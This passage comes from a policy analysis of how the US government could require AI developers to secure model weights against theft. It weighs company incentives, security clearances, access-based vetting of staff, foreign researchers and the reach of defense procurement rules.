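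Developers also have a strong motive to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property, because a theft could give a rival years of work. They know their systems better than a procurement official does and can change a defense in an afternoon. The trouble with CMMC supports this view, since it shows that a detailed standard can take up money and staff time for years without being fully implemented.

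A company's loss from a theft can be much smaller than the country's. Suppose stolen weights would cost the developer $5 billion in sales and cost the United States $50 billion through cyberattacks and lost military advantage. A sensible company would spend enough to protect its $5 billion, but no customer or shareholder would pay it to prevent the country's $50 billion loss. The published policies fit this pattern, with firmer commitments to stop criminals and commercial spies than to stop governments.

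The administration's own practice has also become less voluntary. Over the summer it worked with companies on secret safety measures, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, and lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc". By October it had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes the security of weights, so it does little to persuade them that the weights are safe.

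### Whether secrecy rules stop state thieves

Classified systems have suffered serious losses. Clearances reduce the danger from insiders but do not remove it. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including files it uses to decide who gets a clearance.

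Thieves still have good reason to prefer unclassified networks. In 2018 The Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor, which had kept it on an unclassified network even though it was highly sensitive. Thieves could similarly target the commercial copy of a model that also runs on a Secret network.

A developer cannot air-gap a model it serves to the public, so cleared-contractor rules would add only vetting, inspection and reporting. Those measures would help against a recruited employee but much less against a network intruder, for whom technical limits on copying are a more useful defense. Considering only theft, the case for a separate standard is therefore stronger, and that standard could include government vetting for the small group of people with the most access.

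### Foreign staff and speed

The proposals differ most in how they would affect research teams. Requiring ordinary clearances would exclude most of a developer's foreign researchers. Losing them would slow the work, and some might take their knowledge to a rival abroad, which would also weaken security.

A standard based on access could avoid much of this. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical employees but lets only 40 of them copy complete weights. It could vet those 40 intensively and let everyone else run experiments through monitored tools. But a researcher who writes code that runs beside the weights might still hide instructions in it to leak the weights a little at a time. Someone would have to review that code, which would delay every experiment.

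The acceptable delay depends on what the developer is protecting. A two-day wait before exporting a finished model does little harm, but the same wait before each of several hundred small experiments a week could severely disrupt a laboratory's work. Section 1513 allows these cases to be treated differently because it directs the secretary to match requirements to the task. A blanket clearance rule would need exceptions to do the same.

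### How far a buyer should reach into a supplier's business

Companies have a fair complaint about government contract rules that extend to the rest of their business. In its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a Senate proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends at any company with a department contract. It warned that such "punitive strings" could drive companies out of defense work. The letter did not discuss the security of AI weights, but an AI developer could make a fairly strong version of the same argument because the department initially committed so little to each developer.

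Congress has imposed company-wide conditions before, though. Since 2020, Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense act has barred federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if the equipment is unrelated to the contract. Congress decided that a weakness elsewhere in a supplier's business could endanger the government. An AI developer's commercial business is more closely connected to what it delivers to the government, because the commercial and delivered weights can be the same file, and the next version comes from the same training systems.

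A stronger objection is that purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the department. A developer that found the requirements too expensive could give up its defense contracts, and its weights would be just as useful to a thief. The department can also put a company outside the rules by refusing to buy from it. It canceled Anthropic's prototype agreement in 2026, so Section 1513 might not bind Anthropic unless another part of the department, such as the National Security Agency, has an agreement for one of Anthropic's models. A general law could cover every frontier developer, regardless of its customers.
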